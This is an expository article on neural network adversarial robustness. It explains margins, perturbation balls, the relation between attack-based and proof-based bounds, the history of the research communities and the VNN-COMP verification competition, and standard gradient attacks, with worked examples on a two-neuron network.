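# Attacks and proofs in neural network robustness research, and the work that joins them

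## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then mislabels an altered copy that a person cannot tell apart from the original. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which uses the panda illustration, dates the first experimental observation of the effect to 2013. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) show in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a small change to one author's own snapshot turns the output of MobileNetV2, a published image classifier, from "Siberian husky" to "wallaby".

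Some researchers search for such inputs, and others try to prove that none exist. Both groups need an exact definition of these inputs, and they largely use the same one.

### Classifiers, margins and balls

A classifier takes an input, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total z. The most common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is "on" when z is positive, and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear formula in its inputs, which makes it possible to reason about the network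 exactly.

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. Developers then test the network on a separate set of examples. After that, the weights and biases stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function, however large.

The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so, as Huchette and colleagues note, a robustness check can leave it out. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the input. If "panda" scores 7.1 and the runner-up "bear" scores 4.6, a picture of a panda has a margin of 2.5.

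"Slightly" needs a definition too. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε. This way of measuring distance is the ℓ∞ norm. With two coordinates, the "ball" is a square. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable robustness, also covers the ℓ2 norm, which gives a circle, and the ℓ1 norm, which gives a diamond. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel move up or down independently by as much as a tenth of the full range. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible model of a small change.

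The worst-case margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the ball:

worst-case margin at x = minimum of m(x′) over all x′ in the ball around x

The network is robust at x if this minimum is positive. With ten classes, the minimization splits into nine problems, one for each wrong class, and all nine minimums must be positive.

Definitions differ on whether the network must classify the original input correctly, which affects how many inputs count as robust. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require only that every input in the ball get the same label as the centre. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball passes that test but fails the one above, because the margin is measured from the correct class and is already negative at the centre. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization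 of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found no consensus on the term and proposed a general template with three parts: which inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the original, and what change in behaviour counts as a failure. Their template also covers the reverse question of finding the nearest input that causes a given failure. The two questions are closely related, since a program that can settle the first for any given radius can find the critical radius by repeatedly halving the search range.

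### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs. Let the correct class have the constant score c, and let the only other class have the sum of the two ReLUs as its score. The margin is then

m(x) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ball is centred on the input (0, 0), where both ReLUs output zero and the margin is c. Each coordinate may move by up to 1 in either direction, so the ball is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases, and the margin is a linear formula in each.

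| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Margin | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | c − 2·x1 | c − 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | c − x1 − x2 | c − 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | c − x1 + x2 | c − 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | c | c |

When both units are on, x2 cancels out and the margin depends only on x1. When just one is on, the margin is lowest at a corner. The exact worst-case margin is therefore c − 2. For c = 2.5 it is 0.5, and the network is robust at the centre. For c = 1.5 it is −0.5, and the point (1, 0) is an adversarial example because both ReLUs output 1 there, giving a margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

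The same calculation with radius ε instead of 1 gives c − 2ε. This is zero at the critical radius, c/2, which is 1.25 for the robust version and 0.75 for the other.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a bounding method with the same pair of neurons on the same square. One of its constraints simplifies to ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 + x1. The right-hand side is at most 2 in the square, which agrees with the table.

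Checking every case quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, very few by the standards of image recognition, yet 2³⁰⁰ is a 91-digit number. For most networks, researchers therefore bound the worst-case margin instead of computing it case by case.

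### Bounds from above and below

An attack searches the ball for an input with a negative margin. The margin at the point where it ends is at least as large as the smallest margin in the ball, so an attack always yields an upper bound on the worst-case margin. If that bound is negative, the network is not robust in the ball, since the point is an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. A positive bound shows very little, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

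A proof instead establishes a lower bound on the margin across the whole ball, usually by analysing an easier problem whose answer is at most the true minimum. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at that input against every attack that stays inside the ball, including attacks not yet invented. If it is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

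Written out:

proved lower bound ≤ worst-case margin ≤ margin at the best point an attack finds

Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaches to the same quantity from opposite sides. They add that an attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would amount to a complete proof method. The two differ in what they can guarantee when they fall short.

Margins are easier to keep track of, but much of the training literature uses loss, a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks. This reverses the inequalities, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a proof gives an upper bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) correctly uses both conventions within a page, deriving an upper bound on loss from lower bounds on score differences.

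### From single inputs to accuracies

Papers usually report shares of a test set rather than margins for individual images. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier (a program that tries to prove such properties) has proved robust. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. Researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a positive worst-case margin. It lies between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy.

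The order follows from the definitions. If the proofs are valid, every input with a proof is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. Every robust input survives every attack, because the ball contains nothing for an attack to find, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Natural accuracy is at least as high as all of them, because the ball includes the unmodified input. These comparisons assume the same network, test inputs and radius.

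*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares an attack, an earlier proof method and an exact method on a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.1. The paper gives error rates, which are converted to accuracies here. The network classifies 98.11% of unmodified test images correctly, and 95.89% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based attack. The earlier proof method had certified 94.18%. The exact method gave a definite answer for every image and found that the true figure was 95.62%, so the attack overestimated robustness by about a quarter of a percentage point and the earlier proof method underestimated it by almost one and a half.

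The distinction matters when comparing networks. Another network in the same experiments has the same architecture as the first but was trained differently, and 95.90% of its test images survive PGD, so the two are equal by that measure. Tjeng and colleagues could not determine whether every image was robust for this network within their time limit, so they could only place its true robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. It could be slightly more robust than the first or almost three percentage points less robust, and neither the attack results nor the proofs are enough to tell which.

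Both outer numbers also depend on the tools behind them. Empirical robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, and for this reason *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists separate figures for a 100-step PGD attack and for AutoAttack, another widely used attack, on the same 1,000 images. Certified accuracy depends just as much on the verifier. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe an MNIST network for which a cheap verifier certified 14% of inputs and an expensive one 22%. Run in sequence, the two certified 36%, against a ceiling of 48%. The network never changed. An input counts as certified as soon as any one valid proof exists, so proofs from different verifiers add up. (Maleki and Adibi use the phrase "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, and their margin has the opposite sign,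 so a quick reading can turn their results upside down.)

### What a verifier may answer

The ordering above assumes that the proofs are valid. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. Some definitions are stricter. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires that every counterexample the verifier returns be genuine. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reports either that the property holds or that it doesn't.

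Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound but proves nothing, and the answers of a program that settles every question by guessing can't be trusted. Researchers want programs that are always sound and as complete as the available computing power allows.

| Method | Network is robust at the input | Network is not robust at the input |
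|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete verifier, unlimited time | proved | refuted |
| Sound and complete verifier, time limit | proved or unknown | refuted or unknown |
| Sound but incomplete verifier, bounds only | proved or unknown | unknown |
| Attack alone | unknown | refuted or unknown |

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, though a longer limit lets it resolve more cases. Many verifiers also run an attack, so even an incomplete one can sometimes show that a network is not robust.

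In the yearly competition for these programs, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, enough to cancel fifteen correct ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. This is sensible because checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, while checking a claim about every point in a ball means solving the original problem again. It also means that a false "proved" can go unnoticed if no rival program finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a test suite for verifiers, created because programming errors can break a method that is sound in theory.

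### One ball at a time

The property described so far concerns a single input and the ball around it, so researchers call it local robustness. A proof for one ball establishes nothing directly about inputs outside it. It also doesn't prove that the network is robust around the other inputs in the ball, since each has its own ball.

The two-neuron network shows this. With c = 2.5, it is robust at (0, 0) for radius 1. The point (1, 0) lies in that ball, and the network classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.5. But the network is not robust at (1, 0) for the same radius, because the ball around that point contains (2, 0), where the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

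Training cannot remove this entirely. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, observe that no classifier that assigns more than one class can be robust at every input, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary between classes. They ask how large the margin at an input must be before a given perturbation can no longer change the class. In the two-neuron network, moving each coordinate by at most 1 lowers the margin by at most 2, so every input with a margin above 2 is safe. For real networks, this question is much harder to answer than the local one because it covers all inputs at once.

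Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore only a sample-based estimate of how often robustness can be proved for new inputs. If new inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, a certified accuracy of 94% suggests that a verifier could prove robustness for roughly 94% of them, but it doesn't indicate which ones. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes running the check on each input as it arrives. The correct class is unknown at that point, so the check can only establish that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

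## Why did separate research communities form, and how separate are they now?

Three groups of researchers came to study robustness through different problems. Engineers who wanted to put neural networks in aircraft had to show that no input could produce a dangerous output. Specialists in mathematical optimisation had long studied decisions that must still work when the data are uncertain. Machine learning and security researchers wanted to know how a spammer could get past a filter. By 2017 all three were asking whether a small change to an input can change a network's output, but they accepted different kinds of answers to that question.

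### Aircraft software and formal verification

An aircraft's computer has to calculate how much fuel is in a tank from several sensor readings. Engineers traditionally stored such relationships in look-up tables, which become unwieldy as the number of inputs grows. A trained neural network could be a compact replacement. But Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wrote that a reputation for unpredictability had held back the use of neural networks in safety-critical software. In a patent on the same idea, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that this reputation came from confusing training, which can be unpredictable, with the trained network, which is a fixed function like a table and should be no harder to certify.

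Zakrzewski's method evaluates the network on a uniform grid of inputs and then bounds what can happen between the grid points. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d. For a network f with one input, and neighbouring grid points a and b that lie a distance h apart, every output between them satisfies

(f(a) + f(b) − K·h) / 2 ≤ output ≤ (f(a) + f(b) + K·h) / 2

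If the outputs at the two points are 2.0 and 2.1, h is 0.1 and K is 3, then every output between the two points lies in the range 1.9 to 2.2. Repeating this for every cell of the grid gives bounds over the whole input range, and a finer grid tightens them.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten points per input, a network with three inputs needs 1,000 evaluations and one with five needs 100,000. A network that reads MNIST digits has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and would need 10⁷⁸⁴. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged that this growth restricts the method to problems with few inputs and investigated a randomised alternative.

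*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extends the Lipschitz technique to another type of network. It explains that this work is needed because, before a model goes into a civilian aircraft, testing must verify that no combination of inputs produces an undesirable output. Like robustness, this is a claim about every input in a set.

Other aviation researchers settled for weaker evidence. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) covered the subject for two NASA research centres. *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) noted that networks did not fit the accepted ways of developing and certifying software, and that one of the few methods available was to test them on data similar to the training data. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation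 of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann studied a flight controller whose network keeps learning in the air, so Zakrzewski's argument about fixed functions did not apply. Their tool computes a band around the network's output that should contain the true value with 95% probability. In simulations of an F-15, the band widened when a control surface jammed. Gupta and Schumann complained that machine learning theory usually offers too little rigorous support for verification.

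Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella introduced automated reasoning to neural network verification in 2010. They wanted to prove that a network's output stays within set bounds whenever its inputs stay within given intervals. They translated the network into constraints for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Their networks were tiny, with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, credits Zakrzewski with the first analytical approach and the 2010 paper with the first algorithmic one.

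The field's best-known test case also came from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system whose networks take five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and choose one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls it the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. The engineers who designed the software also wrote the properties to prove. One states that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". These are the 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues analysed in 2017 with their verifier, Reluplex.

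### Optimisation under uncertainty

The goal of robust optimisation is to find a decision that works for every value of the uncertain data within a specified set, not only for the most likely value. For a classifier, the uncertain data are the inputs, and the set can be a perturbation ball.

For a linear classifier the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose the margin is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. An adversary who may move each coordinate by up to ε will push every coordinate in the direction that hurts, which gives

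worst-case margin = w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the worst input lowers the margin by exactly 0.3. The same calculation produces both that input and the guarantee, so there is no gap here between attack and proof.

In 2009 Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor applied this kind of reasoning to support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Developers normally train them with a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that this is equivalent to dropping the penalty and training against worst-case changes to the training inputs, which is a form of robust optimisation.

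The simple formula does not work for networks with hidden layers, but a change in network design gave optimisation researchers another way to study them. Huchette and colleagues recount that developers used to build networks from smooth, S-shaped functions, but largely switched to ReLUs after experiments in 2010 and 2011 found that ReLUs performed competitively. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and researchers in operations research, the applied study of decisions, had worked on problems with linear pieces for decades. Their methods include mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. A variable that is 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is off or on. Several groups published such encodings of trained networks in 2016 and 2017, including Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact results on MNIST appeared in the previous section.

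### From spam filters to image classifiers

Security researchers had to account for opponents from the start. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters messages to get past the filter and the filter's designer anticipates the alterations. The following year Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that a spammer can get messages through by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues made the search for such alterations systematic, using gradients to find changes that would get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks.

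Later that year Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers fail on images with changes too small to see. This attracted far more attention than the spam work had. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the growth of research that followed as explosive. Leofante and colleagues write that the discovery also "refueled" verification, a line of research that had mostly served avionics.

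The new work on verification took its central question from the attack literature. According to Meng and colleagues, verifiers commonly use the ℓ∞ norm because it matches the ε in the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

### Two kinds of optimisation

A gradient attack is itself an optimisation method, so the resulting split is not between machine learning and optimisation. The attack tries to minimise the margin over the perturbation ball, which is the same problem that a mixed-integer program solves. Szegedy and colleagues used a standard numerical optimiser to find their adversarial examples.

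A gradient attack searches locally, moving from one input to a better one nearby, while a proof needs a global method that accounts even for inputs it never evaluates.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how much the results can differ. With c = 1.5, the margin is 1.5 at (−0.5, 0) and at every nearby point, because both ReLUs are off. A gradient search that starts there stops because the gradient is zero, although the margin at (1, 0) is −0.5. A practical attack would restart from other points and probably find the failure, but it provides no way to tell when it has tried enough of them.

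### Testing the explanations for the split

Participants have written directly about two possible causes: the networks each group studied and the evidence each group expected. The case for the other three (computing tools, computational hardness and publication venues) rests mostly on inference.

Cordeiro and colleagues write that verification started with networks that control autonomous systems and only later spread to properties such as robustness. A controller has a few inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer can write down what it must do. Nobody can write a formula for which arrays of 784 brightness values depict a seven, which is a large part of why people train networks to recognise one. Anyone verifying an image classifier therefore has to settle for requirements about small regions around known images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*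 (2024), an experience report on one such project, describes how hard it is in practice to find suitable regions.

This explains the early years better than the later ones. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the problems in the first competition, held in 2020, included ACAS Xu but also MNIST digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, both standard in attack papers.

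The standards of evidence also differed. Aircraft software must comply with an international standard called DO-178. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that developers traditionally met it through reviews and extensive testing, which account for more than half the cost of producing the software. In the 2010s, a revision, DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 allowed formal methods, with an emphasis on soundness. Engineers now use a program called Astrée to prove that aircraft code of up to a few million lines is free of certain kinds of run-time errors. Urban and Miné treat this as the "golden standard" for machine learning.

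Machine learning models are usually judged by their accuracy on a test set. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot conceded that this is inadequate for security. Finding n failures shows that there are at least n, but security requires confidence that there are at most n. "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," they wrote. They added that testing had been enough until then because networks were so easy to break that tests exposed their flaws.

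Their own advice shows how strong the habit was. They recommended CleverHans, a library of standard attacks they had helped create, and wrote that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their argument earlier in the post, high accuracy doesn't show this, because a better attack might succeed.

DO-178C can't have started the split, because Zakrzewski was already bounding errors over all inputs about a decade before that revision, and Gupta and Schumann were offering 95% bands for flight control. In 2001, Zakrzewski cited the "utmost scrutiny" that new algorithms faced in civil aviation. That older culture of scrutiny is a more plausible cause than any particular document.

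Computing tools probably reinforced the difference. Deep learning frameworks run on graphics processors (GPUs) and include automatic differentiation, which calculates gradients for almost any network. A researcher who can train a network with one of these frameworks can attack it with little extra code. Verification researchers relied on solvers built for ordinary processors (CPUs), and every team in the 2020 competition used only CPUs. By 2022, the top three teams all used GPUs.

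Meng and colleagues' survey offers a rough measure of the same change by listing the software frameworks that 39 verification methods support. None of the nine methods dated 2017 or earlier supports PyTorch or TensorFlow, which later became the dominant deep learning frameworks. Of the 30 later methods, 15 do. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shift, because both frameworks were new in 2017 and four of the nine earlier methods supported older ones. It also can't show whether incompatible tools caused the separation between researchers or resulted from it. The developers of the navigation network did report that installing verifiers, connecting them to the network and getting them to run took substantial effort.

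Computational hardness explains the split less well than it first appears to, because it affects both communities. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Attackers and verifiers face the same yes-or-no question, whether an adversarial example exists, so the result applies to both and each has to give something up. Attack researchers kept speed and large networks, but they cannot conclude from a failed search that no adversarial example exists. According to Meng and colleagues, many early verifiers kept soundness and completeness but gave up any assurance of finishing in reasonable time, whereas later ones more often gave up completeness.

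Experience with training may have made local search feel like the natural choice. Huchette and colleagues note that gradient descent generally isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, yet the networks it produces tend to work well on new data. People who train networks therefore have good reason to trust local search for training, where good weights are enough. That reason doesn't apply to claims about worst-case robustness, which require the worst input and not just a bad one.

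It is hard to argue that publication venues first separated the groups, because two of the three early lines of work reached machine learning readers. Zakrzewski presented the 2001 paper at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Only Pulina and Tacchella published at a verification conference, Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Separate conferences may have helped preserve the division later by giving each group reviewers who shared its expectations.

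### What researchers say about the divide

Complaints about the separation have continued long after 2017, mainly from the verification side. Urban (2024) wrote that much of the research on verifying machine learning had proceeded with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community, where it often goes underappreciated". The remark appears in *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, the abstract of a keynote to program analysis specialists, in which Urban proposed to make formal methods more appealing to the ML community.

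A diagram by Cordeiro and colleagues shows the state of the art as two parallel pipelines. In one, machine learning researchers take an informally stated property and train a network towards it, usually with adversarial examples. In the other, verification researchers write a property in a formal language and try to prove it for a trained network. The two properties are supposed to be the same, and so are the two versions of the network, but the diagram joins each pair only with a dotted line, meaning that researchers want the connection but have not established it. The versions of the network differ because training uses the limited-precision numbers of real computers, while many proofs assume exact numbers.

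Some of the mismatch comes from the lack of an agreed definition of robustness. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found no systematic comparison of the notions in use, some of which researchers never state explicitly. A network trained for one notion can fail verification against another even if nobody made a mistake.

These statements come from well-placed people, but they are not neutral. Urban was making the case for a research programme. Cordeiro and colleagues, several of whom help to run VNN-COMP and so know the verification side best, were inviting programming language researchers to work on the problem. None of the statements includes figures on how often the groups cite each other or work together.

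### Contact between the groups

There is plenty of evidence of contact between the two communities. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, a leading designer of attacks, wrote a paper with three of the researchers who developed Reluplex. They used the verifier to check how close attacks come to finding the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. Goodfellow and Papernot's blog post from that year describes Reluplex and two earlier verifiers in some detail. It also thanks Marta Kwiatkowska, who co-wrote one of them, for spotting a wrong colour in an animation's legend. This is only slight evidence of collaboration, but it shows that a verification researcher was reading the attackers' blog closely.

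In 2018 Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry presented the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Madry was known for adversarial training and Kolter for training with proved bounds, and their abstract emphasized recent verification-based approaches to formal guarantees. By then individual researchers were moving between venues. In 2019 Singh and colleagues published their multi-neuron bounding method at NeurIPS and a related verifier, DeepPoly, at a leading programming languages conference. Tjeng and colleagues published their mixed-integer work at a machine learning conference the same year.

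The boundary between optimisation and formal verification has faded the most. Leofante and colleagues already treated mixed-integer programming as a form of automated reasoning in their survey, alongside logic-based solvers. The verifier that won the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines methods from all three traditions. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it runs on PyTorch and GPUs, uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds, splits hard problems into cases, and calls a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

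Operations research still has its own readership. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial for members of INFORMS, the field's main professional society. It covers robustness to attacks, among other topics, and assumes readers know optimisation and basic machine learning but nothing about "responsible" machine learning.

### The verification competition

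VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, is the longest-lasting institution to come out of this work. Its organisers trace it to a 2019 symposium of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. Participants submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on collections of networks and properties.

The first edition was deliberately informal. It had no winner, and the teams ran the tests on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 CPUs, so their results were not comparable. Brix et al. and Kaulen et al. document how the organisers tightened the rules.

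| Year | Teams evaluated | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | first edition, each team on its own hardware |
| 2021 | 12 | cloud machines of equal cost, common file formats |
| 2022 | 11 | automated evaluation, a counterexample required to back a claimed violation |
| 2025 | 7 | no bonus for speed |

An entry in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers group related entries into benchmarks and weight every benchmark equally, however many entries it contains. In 2025 there were 25 benchmarks, and the main track consisted of the 16 that at least half of the participants voted for.

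The file formats are a practical link between the communities. Networks are supplied in ONNX, which deep learning developers use to move models between frameworks. Properties are supplied in VNN-LIB, which is based on a language that verification researchers already used for their solvers. A verifier that reads both can in principle check a network from any laboratory. The formats are still developing, and Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025.

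Attacks are also part of the competition. In 2021 the organisers ran a simple attack on each problem and cut the reward from 10 points to 1 if the attack succeeded, so that teams would earn little for finding easy failures. They dropped this rule the next year, but many verifiers still run their own attacks.

The competition is limited evidence of integration, though. The number of teams has not grown since 2021. Brix and colleagues noted a widening gap between the number of teams that register and the number that submit a tool, and suggested that supporting so many kinds of benchmark takes more effort than some teams can manage. All seven teams that finished in 2025 came from universities or public research institutes, and none came from a company that develops large AI models.

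The competition is also still tied to the verification community. Its results come out at a symposium held alongside CAV, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) addressed researchers "interested in formal methods". To reach a wider audience, the organisers ran a half-day session in January 2026 at the AAAI conference in Singapore for what they called the "Broader AI Community", with demonstrations of how to run a verifier and propose a benchmark.

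### Measuring the separation

No bibliometric study appears to have measured how separate the groups are, so the available evidence is indirect. Meng and colleagues gathered their 39 verification methods from machine learning, security and software engineering publications, so verification papers are not confined to verification venues. Citations also cross between the groups. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, traces research on neural network verification back to Pulina and Tacchella.

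Verification researchers have adopted attack researchers' definition of a small change, as well as their datasets, software frameworks and hardware. Attack researchers seem to have adopted formal specifications and solvers less often, which fits Urban's complaint that machine learning researchers undervalue verification work. This comparison rests on a limited set of examples, and research on training networks with proved bounds is an important exception.

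Individual papers can find a wide audience. For *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning*, a 2021 tutorial at a European machine learning conference, Xiaowei Huang listed papers from conferences on verification, software engineering and artificial intelligence. The most cited was a verification paper from CAV 2017, with 623 citations. That total doesn't separate citations by other verification researchers from citations by people who train or attack networks, and only the second kind would show that the groups read each other's work.

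## How do gradient attacks work, and what does a failed attack show?

Most of the evidence for robustness in machine learning papers comes from attacks that follow a gradient. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to change the weights and lower the loss. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input and raise the loss. Each step takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network, as a training step does.

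### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct class, and ∇L is a list of slopes, one per input coordinate. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to support their hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If the margin were linear across the ball, as it is for a linear classifier, this one step would find the exact worst case. Networks with hidden layers are not linear, but the step often works on them. One network tested in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

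Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

next x = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any point that has left the ball back into it, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, so an attacker can rerun it from another point if it fails.

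Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that causes a misclassification instead of fixing the radius in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the objective as

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

where the last term is the distance from the original input. A large λ favours small changes and a small λ favours misclassification, and the attack uses binary search to find the value that gives the closest adversarial example. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel.

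Carlini and Wagner also found that the choice of L can make a large difference. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The Carlini–Wagner loss, as it is now known, is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

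### Attacking the two-neuron network

As the previous section noted, a gradient search can get stuck on the two-neuron network. How often this happens depends on where the search starts. With c = 1.5, the network's margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the worst-case margin in the square is −0.5. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever the margin falls, so an attack on either loss moves in the same direction.

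At the centre, both ReLUs receive an input of 0. A ReLU has no single slope at 0, so this calculation follows the common convention of setting the slope to 0. The computed gradient is then zero in both coordinates, so FGSM returns the centre unchanged. PGD started at the centre stays there however many steps it takes, and gives a margin of 1.5.

Starting from a random point usually fixes this. From (0.2, 0.6) with α = 0.25, only the first ReLU is on, and the attack increases both coordinates:

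| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.85) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.70, 1.00) | −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.95, 1.00) | −0.45 |
| 4 | (1.00, 1.00) | −0.50 |

The attack finds an adversarial example at step 2 and the exact worst case at step 4. But both ReLUs are off wherever x1 ≤ −|x2|, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square, so an attack that starts there gets stuck, just as it does at the centre. An attack that starts anywhere else reaches a margin of −0.5.

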